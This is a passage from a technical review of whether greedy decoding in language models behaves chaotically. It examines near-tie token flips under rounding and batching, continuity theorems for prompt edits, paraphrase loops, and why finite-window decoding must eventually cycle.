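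The two groups could still differ in the direction of the error, which the total distance doesn't measure. Only the part of the error that changes the gap between the top two tokens can swap them. Du and colleagues measured this part separately. It averaged 0.025 in the diverging group and 0.026 in the agreeing group, and an equivalence test confirmed that the averages were about the same. The result was similar for Qwen2.5-3B.

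Small margins at the flips are weak evidence for the theory, because if rounding shifts a gap by about 0.04, flips can only happen at margins of roughly that size or less. The hidden-state distances are more informative. If errors had grown exponentially in some runs until they overcame the margin, the diverging group should have had larger errors, but it didn't.

The number format also creates some of the ties. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by less can round to the same value. A measured margin of zero can hide a small preference for one token. In 30 of the 59 diverging runs, the top two logits were exactly equal at the point of divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found such exact ties at 1.16 percent of greedy steps in the median combination of model and text.

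Du and colleagues also recalculated the logits in 32-bit arithmetic only at steps where the margin was below 0.001, about one step in a hundred. The share of problems with identical outputs rose from 41 to 63 percent. Recalculating only the top two candidates worked as well as recalculating the whole vocabulary, while recalculating at every step did slightly worse, at 60 percent. When they moved the output matrix to a coarser 8-bit format, flips occurred at larger margins, with a median of 0.0625 for TinyLlama. The effects of both the recalculation and the coarser format fit a mechanism in which a perturbation has to exceed the margin to flip a token.

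They also examined how these near ties form inside the network by applying the output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a provisional top token at each layer. One layer before the end, the two number formats still agreed on this token in about 97 percent of the diverging problems. This token matched the final bfloat16 token in only 39 percent of those problems, compared with 90 percent of the agreeing problems. The top candidates were thus already close in both runs before the last layer, and the small difference in arithmetic then determined which one was selected.

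### From flips per step to first-divergence time

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often a run meets a near tie close enough for rounding to change the top-ranked token. They ran fixed passages through Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, first alone and then in a batch of 32, which changes the rounding, and compared the top-ranked next token at each position. It changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. Running the passages alone a second time changed none.

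| Margin | Positions | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 14,090 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 0 |

Every flip occurred at a margin below 0.05. Only 4.4 percent of positions with margins that small flipped, because the shift must also be large enough and favour the runner-up token. The largest shift in any margin was 0.086, which was too small to flip most positions. The cut-off of 0.05 is specific to this model and number format. In bfloat16, where neighbouring numbers are eight times as far apart, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems had flips at margins of up to 0.5.

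The flip rate gives a rough estimate of when two runs first diverge. If every step had the same independent chance p = 62/32,640 of a flip, the chance that two runs still matched after n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The median first-divergence time would then be about 365 tokens. A tenth of the runs would diverge within 55 tokens, and another tenth would still match after 1,200. First-divergence times can therefore vary widely even if the risk per step is constant and no difference between the runs grows. On another graphics card, the same model in bfloat16 had 320 flips in 32,640 positions, which would give a median of about 70 tokens.

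Real decoding steps are not independent, because the tokens of a passage share a context. There may be many near ties where a text could continue in several ways, and none in a copied name or a standard formula. The number of near ties also varies between prompts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore treat whole sequences, not single tokens, as the independent units in their statistics.

Du and colleagues' results on harder mathematics problems, which had much longer answers, provide a test of this. TinyLlama's average answer grew from about 170 tokens to 606. If every token carried the same independent risk of divergence, the 59 percent divergence on the short answers should have risen to about 96 percent, but it was 56 percent. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same calculation predicts 95 percent, and the observed figure was 70 percent. The harder set had only 50 problems,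 which differed from the easier ones in more than length, but the gaps are too large to ignore. One likely explanation is that prompts with many near ties diverge early, leaving mostly prompts with few near ties.

Assuming that token changes are independent can still give a good estimate of how many answers diverge at a single answer length. In the fine-tuned model mentioned above, batching changed the top token at 197 positions across 256 answers, or about 0.77 per answer. If these changes were scattered at random, about 54 percent of the answers would contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 percent diverged. The approximation fails when a rate measured on short answers is applied to much longer ones.

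### The density of near ties

Felicio derives a formula for the flip rate from the number of near ties. The study compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies, for example with weights stored in fewer bits. Each copy read the same text as its original, so an early change could not affect the later comparisons. The formula is

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) · E|Δg| / 2

Here ρ(0) is the density of margins just above zero, meaning the share of steps per unit of margin, and E|Δg| is the average size of the shift in the gap between the top two tokens. If the gap shifts by 0.01, only steps with margins below 0.01 are at risk, and their share is about 0.01 · ρ(0). The formula includes a factor of one half because about half of the shifts widen the gap. In Felicio's measurements, 50.4 percent of the shifts at fragile positions closed the gap in the median case.

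The formula assumes that shifts are small and unrelated to the margin, and it counts only swaps between the top two tokens. It still worked well across five sets of text, where the median ratio of observed to predicted flips ranged from 0.93 to 1.09. It is less accurate on the FP16 figures from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, where 4.3 percent of positions had margins below 0.05, a density of about 0.86, and the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.011. The average shift can't be larger than that, so the formula gives a flip rate of at most about 0.46 percent, compared with the observed 0.19 percent. One reason may be that FP16 rounds about half of the shifts to exactly zero and the others to multiples of a fixed step, whereas the formula treats margins as continuous.

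The formula also suggests that near ties can be distinguished from chaos by how the time to first divergence depends on the length r of the perturbation. If the flip rate is proportional to r, the time should grow in proportion to 1/r, at least while the risk per step stays roughly constant, so a perturbation a tenth as large should take about ten times as long to change a token. If the perturbation instead grows exponentially, the time should grow only with the logarithm of 1/r, and a perturbation a tenth as large should need ln(10)/λ extra steps.

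The existing data are not enough to tell which of these predictions is right. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared number formats on the same graphics card, bfloat16 shifted the gaps about eight times as much as FP16 and produced about seven times as many flips (320 against 45). The number of flips was therefore close to proportional to the size of the shift, but the text was fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small difference grows during free generation. The main nudges used by Jaca and colleagues differ in length by only a factor of two, too narrow a range to distinguish a linear relationship from a logarithmic one.

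### One decision or many

The effect of a near tie depends on what happens after the choice. *Same Text, Different Prediction* compares text classifiers with generation under the same kinds of numerical change. The researchers trained 180 classifiers and varied settings such as batch size while keeping the model and text fixed. In bfloat16, changing the batch changed 30.6 percent of labels where the margin was below 0.01, but only 0.18 percent where it was 0.25 or more. Classifiers are therefore also sensitive at near ties, but a classifier outputs only one label per text, so a changed label cannot affect later choices as a changed token can in generation.

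Greedy decoding selects a token at every step. At a flip rate of 0.19 percent per token, a run of 500 independent selections has a 61 percent chance of at least one flip. The first flipped token then becomes part of the input for later steps, where the logits may differ by far more than rounding could have changed them, so later flips no longer need a near tie of the original kind.

The generation test used three prompts chosen for their different margins at the first generated token. GPT-2 was run on each prompt alone and in a batch of 32.

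| Margin at the first token | First differing token in bfloat16 |
|---|---|
| 0.017 | 14 |
| 0.579 | 4 |
| 2.200 | 9 |

The prompt with the smallest initial margin went longest before diverging. Three prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and there is no reason to expect one from the mechanism, because the margin after the prompt affects only the first token. The first-divergence time depends on the margins at later steps, which are unknown until the model has generated the text. Near ties are therefore better at explaining a divergence afterwards than at predicting it from the prompt. After the original run is complete, its smallest margins show where a small perturbation could change it. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the three prompts diverged within 128 tokens.

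The paper also proves that a label can't change if m > 2 · TV, where m is the difference in probability between the top two classes and TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. All 375 label changes that batching caused in bfloat16 had m ≤ 2 · TV, but so did many predictions that stayed the same. Felicio proves the same limit for next tokens and found no exception at 2.76 million positions where the token changed.

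However, changing the input can flip a choice even when the margin is too large for rounding differences to flip it. Some of the classifiers were based on GPT-2 and had padding (filler tokens that bring texts to equal length) added on the left. Changing the amount of padding shifted the position numbers of all the real tokens and changed about one label in five. Even where the logit margin was at least 4, it changed 363 of roughly 121,000 labels, whereas changing the number format or hardware changed none at that margin in 3.65 million comparisons. A prompt edit also changes the input, so it may be able to flip many steps that are not near ties. The flip condition still holds in these cases, but whether a margin counts as small depends on how much the logits shift.

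### The Token Constraint Bound

The flip condition concerns logits, whereas the evidence for chaos comes mostly from hidden states. The output matrix connects the two. It contains a row w_v for each token v, and the token's logit is w_v · h, where h is the final hidden state. If h changes by Δh, token v gains (w_v − w_a) · Δh on the top token a. The shortest change in h that brings the two level therefore has length

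(z(a) − z(v)) / ‖w_v − w_a‖

When the margin between the top two tokens is small, a small change in the hidden state is usually enough to switch their order. The exception is a pair of tokens with very similar rows in the unembedding matrix, because most changes in the hidden state raise or lower both logits together.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure called the Token Constraint Bound. The version they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference has the title *How Stable Is the Next Token?* They describe the bound as the largest change in the hidden state that a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly. The formal definition is

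δ_TCB = ε / ‖J‖_F

where J is the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to h, ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. To a first approximation, any change in h shorter than δ_TCB changes the list of probabilities by a distance of at most ε.

Liu and colleagues also show that

‖J‖_F² = Σ_i o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

where o_i is the probability of token i and μ is the average of all the rows, weighted by probability. If one token has nearly all the probability, μ lies close to that token's row and every other o_i is tiny. The sum is then small and the bound large, so the prediction counts as stable.

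The bound does not always increase with the margin, however. In 360 cases where the model was confident, the correlation between them was 0.62. Across 309 more varied prompts it was −0.40, so larger bounds tended to go with smaller margins. In that set, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σo_i², which is roughly the number of tokens that share the probability.

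Two examples show why the reversal happens. In the first, two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. In the second, 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.001. If all the rows are equally far from their average, the bound is about 22 times as large in the second example, because each probability is too small to change much in absolute terms. But the top tokens are exactly tied in both examples, so the slightest change could alter the greedy choice.

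The Token Constraint Bound therefore measures the stability of the whole probability distribution rather than the stability of the top token. Liu and colleagues report that it rises with better prompts and reveals instabilities that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not show. For greedy decoding, the margin and the distance between the two tokens' rows are more direct measures.

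### How the difference reaches the near tie

Supporters of the chaotic account could accept the flip condition but object that it explains only where two runs diverge, not how the difference between them became large enough to change the token chosen at that step. Amplification during the latent phase could explain this.

Some of the evidence from Du and colleagues supports this objection. For each of the 59 problems where the outputs diverged, they recalculated the step where this happened, reprocessing all the preceding text in each number format. The formats again chose different tokens in 34 cases. In the other 25 (42 percent) they now agreed, so the original difference had depended on something earlier in the run, probably the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. When Du and colleagues gave the bfloat16 run the FP16 run's cache, it switched to the FP16 token in 47.5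 percent of the 59 cases. Giving the FP16 run the bfloat16 cache switched it to the bfloat16 token in 35.6 percent.

They also count 29 diverging problems in which the margin was above their threshold of 0.001, and attribute these flips to error accumulated earlier. But these steps were still near ties. In a related measurement, the margin at the first differing token averaged 0.015 across all 59 problems, so the average margin for the 29 can't have been more than about 0.03, which is less than the typical shift of 0.037.

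The main reply is that differences can accumulate in the cache without growing exponentially. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the shift varied by only about 5 percent with position in a fixed text. During generation, it was 1.18 times as large at the latest tokens as at the earliest. For comparison, a difference that grew by 1 percent per token would be 2.7 times as large after 100 tokens. Within a single pass, Du and colleagues found roughly linear growth, from a distance of 0.002 at the first layer to 0.93 at the last. The final distance was still only about 1 percent of the hidden state's length. The cache seems to add a fairly steady background difference, which changes the chosen token when the top two are close enough.

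This reply is convincing for rounding, which adds new error at every step. It is weaker for a nudge or an edit that enters once, through the prompt, because these measurements do not track how such a difference changes from token to token. The near-tie account also allows for amplification inside the network, since the layers determine how much a given nudge shifts the logits. The disagreement is about whether that shift keeps growing as the model generates more tokens. A direct test would nudge the prompt and record how much the gap between the top two tokens shifts at each step before the first flip. Exponential growth would appear as a steady rise on a logarithmic scale, whereas a roughly level curve would be enough for the near-tie account.

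## The view that most small edits fade or stay bounded

The evidence for chaos and for near ties comes largely from pairs of runs that diverged. Other researchers ask how often a small change has a lasting effect, and in several settings they find that it usually has none. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves the most general result of this kind. If two prompts end in the same token and differ in a small enough share of their other tokens, the model gives almost the same next-token probabilities for both.

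### The continuity theorem

Write T(α) for the list of next-token probabilities after prompt α, and d(α, β) for the share of positions at which two prompts of equal length have different tokens. The theorem states that for every tolerance ε above zero there is a threshold δ above zero such that, for any two prompts of equal length with the same last token,

d(α, β) ≤ δ implies ‖T(α) − T(β)‖ ≤ ε

where the left side of the second inequality is the largest change in any one token's probability. The threshold depends on the model and on ε but not on the length of the prompt. If δ were one in a thousand, the guarantee would cover one substituted token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and ten in a prompt of 10,000.

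As with logits, a top token that leads by more than 2ε in probability stays on top, here for every prompt within the threshold. The theorem also applies to the latent phase, while two runs still print the same tokens. Their contexts get longer but the number of differing tokens stays the same, so the share of differing tokens falls. The difference between their next-token probabilities must therefore eventually shrink towards zero, so it can't keep growing exponentially from token to token.

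The proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Because all the numbers in the model stay within fixed limits, each token's unnormalized weight lies between two positive constants, c and C. A small share δ of changed tokens can therefore receive at most about δ · C/c of the total attention, and the unchanged tokens determine the rest of the average. Early positions are harder to handle because they attend to so few tokens. The second token, for example, attends only to the first and to itself, so changing the first can alter it greatly. Pasten and colleagues show that these strongly affected positions remain a small share of a long prompt. The next layer therefore receives mostly similar inputs, and they repeat the argument layer by layer.

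The theorem requires position information to stay within fixed limits as the prompt gets longer, which the common rotary method satisfies. The two prompts must also have the same length and the same last token, which rules out many everyday edits. Inserting a word near the start shifts every later token, so a position-by-position comparison counts most of the prompt as changed. The extra space in the GPT-2 proverb lengthened the prompt and changed its last token, so the collapse that followed does not contradict the theorem.

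The theorem proves that δ exists but does not give its size, which could be tiny. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores. If the scores in one attention head can differ by 10, one token can receive about 22,000 times the weight of another, and it would take a prompt of about 2.2 million tokens to bring the first token's share down to 1 percent. The guaranteed fading may therefore begin only in prompts longer than any real context, and experiments are needed to find out whether it begins sooner.

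### Strings of zeros and broken code

Pasten and colleagues gave several models a string of 190 zeros with the instruction to complete the sequence with 0s and 1s. They made 100 variants by turning randomly chosen zeros into ones, leaving the last digit unchanged, and counted how many variants changed the next token. Changing one digit did not change the next token in any model. With nine digits changed, all but two models still produced a 0 every time.

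The changed digits had the largest effect on the next token when most of them were near the end of the string. Changes in the middle had less effect, and changes near the start had almost none. If ordinary text behaves the same way, a prompt edit should lose influence during generation, because each new token puts the edit further from the end.

In another version, they multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length. One token can then keep a large share of the attention however long the prompt becomes, so the theorem no longer applies. Sensitivity rose markedly, which supports their explanation that averaging over many tokens dilutes the effect of an edit.

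A string of zeros is an easy case, though. Its continuation is obvious, so the margin is presumably large, and the near-tie account also predicts that a small edit won't change the token. The test covers only one generated token, and if a single model shows no changes in 100 trials, its true rate of change could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate per token, half of all runs would diverge within 23 tokens.

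Their second experiment used edits that should have changed the output. They made two versions of each of 100 Python functions, one correct and one with a syntax error, typically by replacing a token such as "=" with "for". The models had to output 1 if the code would compile and 0 if it wouldn't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different outputs for the two versions in 21 percent of cases, and Phi-4 in none. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still missed the difference in at least 20 percent of cases. Although this stability is plainly a fault, it is stronger evidence of stability than the zeros, because the models often gave the same answer even when a single token had reversed the correct one.

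Over longer stretches, the same tendency can erase a pattern. Pasten and colleagues asked models to continue strings of 0s with a 1 at regular intervals, and let them generate 505 tokens. Most models continued the pattern when the 1s were close together, but began to produce 0s where a 1 belonged once the spacing passed a threshold that varied between models.

### Disturbing a loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested whether a disturbance lasts by feeding GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps. In append loops, each output joined the end of the running text. In replace loops, it replaced the old text, and in dialogue loops it became the next turn in a conversation between two roles. The program kept only the last 12,000 characters.

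Partway through a run, Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens. Some passages were off-topic prose, and others came from a late step of a different run of the same loop, so they looked as if they belonged. Kaplanski then converted the last 4,000 characters of each run into a vector, grouped the vectors into 12 clusters, and checked whether the disturbed run ended in the same cluster as an undisturbed run from the same start.

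| Loop | Inserted passage | Runs ending in a different cluster from the undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Append | None | 35% |
| Append | Off-topic prose | 22–26% |
| Append | 20 tokens from another run | 42% |
| Append | 400 tokens from another run | 67% |
| Dialogue | 5 tokens of off-topic prose | 62% |
| Replace | Shown to the model for one step only | 12–32% |

The first row is above zero because Kaplanski used sampling at a temperature of 0.8, which chooses each token at random with somewhat sharpened probabilities. Two undisturbed append runs ended in different clusters about a third of the time, and a 20-token passage raised that rate by only seven percentage points.

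Most of the movement in the append loop was also temporary. Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved somewhere else. Escape was more common when the loop kept its full history, so that the inserted passage stayed in the context. Half of those runs ended outside their original cluster after an insertion of about 400 tokens, and 75 to 80 percent did so after 1,500. The dialogue loop was less resistant, and five tokens were enough for a high rate of switching. Overwriting the running text in a replace loop gave the loop a new starting point, which is why these loops seemed even more fragile.

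Kaplanski also measured whether runs from the same start kept spreading apart, using an exponent based on their variance μ in the main direction of spread:

λ = [1 / (2(t₂ − t₁))] · ln(μ(t₂) / μ(t₁))

A flat curve gives an exponent of zero. Kaplanski counts a late exponent of 0.015 or less as contraction, and interprets early growth followed by late contraction as temporary divergence. But a flat late curve is weak evidence for or against chaos, because the logistic map remains chaotic even though its gaps level off too. Only the early part of the curve, while the gaps are still small, could distinguish chaotic from non-chaotic behavior. The cut-off is also generous, since an exponent of 0.015 allows the spread to grow by about a third over 20 steps.

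The loops used sampling, so they can't show how greedy decoding responds to an edit. Random choices alone would soon give two undisturbed runs different wording, so the experiment can't detect wording changes caused by the insertion. It measures whether the text keeps roughly the same subject and style. By that measure, the append loops were fairly stable, much as a benchmark score can stay level while individual predictions change. Greedy decoding would remove most of the background switching, and any remaining difference between paired runs would come from the inserted passage or from rounding.

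### Repeated paraphrasing

Loops that repeatedly rewrite a text come closer to greedy decoding. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into an alternation in which each version resembled the one from two rounds before. With GPT-4o-mini, the edit distance between paragraphs two rounds apart was about 20 percent of their length, compared with 68 percent between a paragraph and its direct paraphrase.

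Wang and colleagues tried to break this cycle by editing 5 percent of the text after every round. Their periodicity score, which is 1 for an exact two-round cycle, started at 0.77. It fell to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and 0.62 when they swapped words around. Part of the fall may come from the edits, because the two texts being compared contain different ones. The score only compares a run with its own past, so it doesn't measure whether an edited run returned to the cycle it would have followed without the edit. The decoding also wasn't strictly greedy, because they generated ten candidates per round at a temperature of 0.6 and kept the most probable.

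Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They took the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles and had four models rephrase each sentence for 50 rounds, giving the model only the latest version as input. The chains typically reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue."

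A deterministic loop with a limited number of possible sentences must eventually repeat, so the informative finding is how quickly these chains repeated. Sampling greatly slowed the repetition. When Geng and colleagues extended sampled chains from GPT-4o-mini to 500 rounds, between 66 and 76 percent of them still produced new sentences in the last 50 rounds.

The Qwen example also shows how a difference can stay bounded without fading. If one greedy chain starts from the sentence with "begin" and another from the sentence with "start", both are already in the same cycle, one step apart. Their outputs will therefore differ in every round, but never by more than one word.

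These chains favour stability more than ordinary generation does. Each round replaces the whole text with a new version of the same meaning, so small differences in wording have many chances to disappear, whereas ordinary greedy generation keeps the prompt and every earlier token in the context. Text length probably matters too. In sampled runs on whole paragraphs, Geng and colleagues seldom saw an exact repetition within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often came back.

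### Evidence that models spread similar prompts apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue against the idea that a model brings similar prompts together. They treat the log probability of a chosen next token y as a smooth function of a hidden state h. If two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function with a straight-line approximation around h₀, gives

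log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here π is the model's probability and g is the gradient, the vector of slopes at h₀. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so, within this approximation,

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the model moved prompts with the same meaning to nearly the same hidden state, the bound would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter. An image classifier trained by Liu and Chu did something like this, drawing pictures of the same class together through most of its layers. Language models instead moved prompts with the same meaning apart. Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 prompt templates and ran them through 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two templates rose from near zero in the first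 layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

The bound can rise without the prediction becoming less stable. For each pair of prompts, the actual change in log probability is the same whichever layer is used to calculate the bound. To first order, it equals the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between g and h₁ − h₀. Two random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the actual change about fifty times smaller than the bound. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one before measuring, which capped distances at 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling, so longer vectors may again account for part of the rise.

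Their direct measurements are more persuasive. With Qwen1.5-4B on one of the science tests, changing the wording shifted the log probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average, or a factor of about 12 in probability. They then overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's. The shift fell to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. Some reduction was to be expected, since the intervention copies part of one computation into the other. But if they had made the states identical at every position, the later layers would have produced identical outputs, so the remaining difference must have come from positions that the intervention left unchanged. This fits the finding by Jaca and colleagues that attention carries differences forward.

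Liu and Chu also found that, in most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They attribute this order to the tokenizer, because a typo often breaks a word into different tokens while a synonym leaves the rest of the sequence intact.

The dispersal they found doesn't contradict the continuity theorem. Their 12 templates differ in length and in how they end. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token, while others end with the last option or an instruction to reply with a letter. Pairs of templates that differ in these ways violate the theorem's conditions, so a large change in the letter's probability is unsurprising.

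Liu and Chu's synonym edits come much closer to those conditions, because they replace one token of a fixed template that always ends in "Answer:". The hidden states still moved apart, but the theorem allows that. One token in a prompt of about a hundred is about 1 percent, which may well be above δ. For these edits, Liu and Chu also report distances between hidden states but not how often the top token changed.

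The results on position are less consistent. In the strings of zeros, late changes mattered most. In the Pythia models tested by Liu and Chu, edits to the second half of the template also moved the hidden state further than edits to the first half, but in Qwen1.5-4B, edits to the first half moved it further. The rule that early edits fade in uniform strings may therefore not apply to instructions, where an early word can change how the model processes everything after it.

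Even when an edit's effect fades, two greedy runs can still diverge if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Their contexts then end in different tokens, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the next step.

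## Whether greedy decoding can be chaotic in the strict sense

Two greedy runs can end up far apart without the system being chaotic in the mathematical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chaotic systems are deterministic, nonlinear and sensitively dependent on their starting state. Greedy decoding in exact arithmetic is deterministic, and attention, normalization and the choice of a top token are all nonlinear, so the dispute is about sensitive dependence. Mathematicians have no universally accepted definition of chaos. A common one, which Wikipedia's *Chaos theory* credits to Robert Devaney, also requires that the system can get from any region of its state space to any other and that repeating paths pass arbitrarily close to every state.

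### Prompts have no arbitrarily close neighbours

Sensitive dependence requires that some prompts arbitrarily close to the original produce runs that separate from the original run. Two different prompts are always at least one edit apart, so the only prompt within half an edit of the original is the original itself, and a run can't separate from itself. The effect of the extra space in the proverb example therefore doesn't meet the definition, however large it is.

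Other ways of measuring distance have the same problem. If we measure by the share of tokens that differ, as Pasten and colleagues do, two different prompts can be arbitrarily close only if both are very long, so any particular prompt still has a nearest neighbour at a fixed distance.

The number of differing tokens also cannot grow exponentially. Suppose two prompts of equal length differ in one token, and we compare the two running texts position by position. Each step adds one token to each text, so the number of differing positions rises by at most one per step and is at most t + 1 after t steps. The average exponential growth rate is therefore at most ln(t + 1)/t, which is 0.24 per step after 10 steps and 0.007 after 1,000, and approaches zero as t grows. Two texts can differ in nearly every new token without having a positive Lyapunov exponent in this measure.

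In exact arithmetic, the embedding nudges used by Jaca and colleagues can be arbitrarily short. Logits change continuously with the nudge, so if the top two tokens never tie exactly during the first n steps, any short enough nudge leaves the first n tokens unchanged. If n is the size of the context window and the model recomputes everything from the tokens in it, the nudged prompt has dropped out after n steps, and the two runs stay identical forever, as with the limited attention windows described earlier. Sufficiently close runs therefore merge around any starting point without exact ties, which rules out sensitive dependence there.

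### Why a greedy loop must repeat

Chaotic motion must not settle into a cycle, but greedy decoding with a fixed window always does. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …*, a control-theory paper on language models, proves this by counting. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the number that fit in the window. Once the window is full, the program drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. The number of possible contexts is then

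N = V + V² + … + V^K

which is finite. Among any N + 1 successive contexts, at least one must occur twice. The greedy choice depends only on the context, so whatever followed the first occurrence also follows the second, and the text repeats from then on.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) trains a toy model on a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit depends on the previous three. There are only 14 contexts of up to three digits. A greedy rule of this kind that illustrates such cycles appends 0 if the last three digits have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd.

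| Starting digits | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0000 0000 … |
| 001 | 1001 1001 … |
| 010 | 1010 1010 … |
| 111 | 1111 1111 … |

Changing one digit of 000 changes the text permanently, but the rule is not chaotic. The eight full contexts fall into four separate cycles, and the starting digits determine which cycle the text follows. A lasting difference between two continuations therefore does not prove chaos, even when the smallest possible edit causes it.

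Random sampling removes this kind of permanent memory because chance can move the model from one cycle to another. In the toy model of Zekri and colleagues, the starting digits stopped mattering after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but still mattered after a million steps at 0.2. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the starting text can matter for ever.

### The same limit in computer simulations of chaos

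Simulations of chaotic systems also have to repeat, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. *Periodicity of chaotic trajectories in realizations of finite computer precisions* gives the example of the logistic map, which never repeats from a typical starting value when computed exactly. With limited precision, one run entered a cycle of 103 values after 15 steps.

In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) repeatedly applied the logistic map to all 1,065,353,217 numbers between 0 and 1 that the 32-bit format can store. After 100 steps, fewer than a million distinct values remained, because different numbers often round to the same next value and then follow the same path. With the 11 significant bits of the FP16 format, 125 remained.

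Their clearest example, the doubling map x' = 2x mod 1, involves no rounding. The map doubles a number and drops the whole part, and it is chaotic in exact mathematics. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. A stored number has finitely many digits, so they eventually run out. Starting from 0.6875 (0.1011 in binary), the map gives 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and then 0 forever.

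These results are consistent with the logistic and doubling maps being chaotic, because the definition of chaos applies to the maps on the real numbers, which the computer's versions approximate only for a limited time. For the logistic map in 32-bit arithmetic, Ah-Weng and Coveney got the most accurate long-run averages after 95 steps, when the error was about 200 times smaller than its eventual value.

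A supporter of the chaotic account could make a similar defence of greedy decoding. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4814 contexts. Since the output may not repeat for that many tokens, knowing that it must eventually repeat is of little use in describing a 500-token answer. Typical cycles would be shorter. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the longest cycle in simulations of chaotic maps grows with the square root of the number of available values. The same rule would give GPT-2 cycles of around 10^2407 tokens.

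Greedy text often starts repeating itself within a few hundred tokens. Having finitely many states guarantees only that some repetition comes eventually, so these early loops must have another cause, although Pakniyat describes them as a direct consequence of the finite number of states. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews a more plausible explanation, in which models learn to copy from their context and each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

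The defence deals with the eventual cycle, but greedy decoding differs from a simulation in another way. A computer's logistic map approximates an exact map on a continuous range of numbers, whereas the tokens don't approximate any exact, continuous text, because choosing one token at each step is part of the method. To apply the strict definition, we have to replace that choice with something continuous.

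### A context that grows

The counting argument also has little bearing on ordinary use, in which the context grows. Zekri and colleagues show that a context shorter than the window can never recur, because each step makes it longer. The whole context can repeat only once the window is full and old tokens start to drop out. Most answers end long before that, so the guaranteed cycle never begins. Devaney's extra conditions fail trivially before the window fills, because a context that only gets longer can neither return to an earlier state nor repeat.

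Pakniyat proves that adding tokens never changes the hidden states at earlier positions, so every later token can attend to the unchanged cached results for an edited word. In a simulated logistic map, two runs merge permanently once they round to the same number. Two greedy runs from different prompts cannot merge in this way even if they print the same tokens, at least until the edit has left the context window.

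In this respect, editing a prompt is more like changing the constant 4 in the logistic map's formula than changing the map's starting value. A new starting value affects later steps only through the current state, whereas a new constant affects every step directly and can change the output at any time, even if the gap between the runs has not been growing. The strict definition of sensitive dependence covers only changes to starting values, so a prompt edit may not be an example of it, even if its effect is very large.

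### The soft-token loop

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones studies a system that avoids these obstacles. The prompt stays fixed, and a single embedding x follows it. The network turns x into logits z(x), and the loop replaces x with the probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings:

F(x) = Σ_v p_v e_v,  p_v = e^(z_v(x)/T) / Σ_u e^(z_u(x)/T)

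Here e_v is the embedding of token v, p_v is its probability, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens. The new vector goes into the same position after the same prompt, so the context does not grow.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model that Jones studied most closely, x is a list of 896 numbers. These numbers can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so x has close neighbours. An average of embeddings can't lie outside the region that the embeddings span, so the motion is bounded. The same smooth function applies at every step, which gives the Lyapunov exponent its usual meaning.

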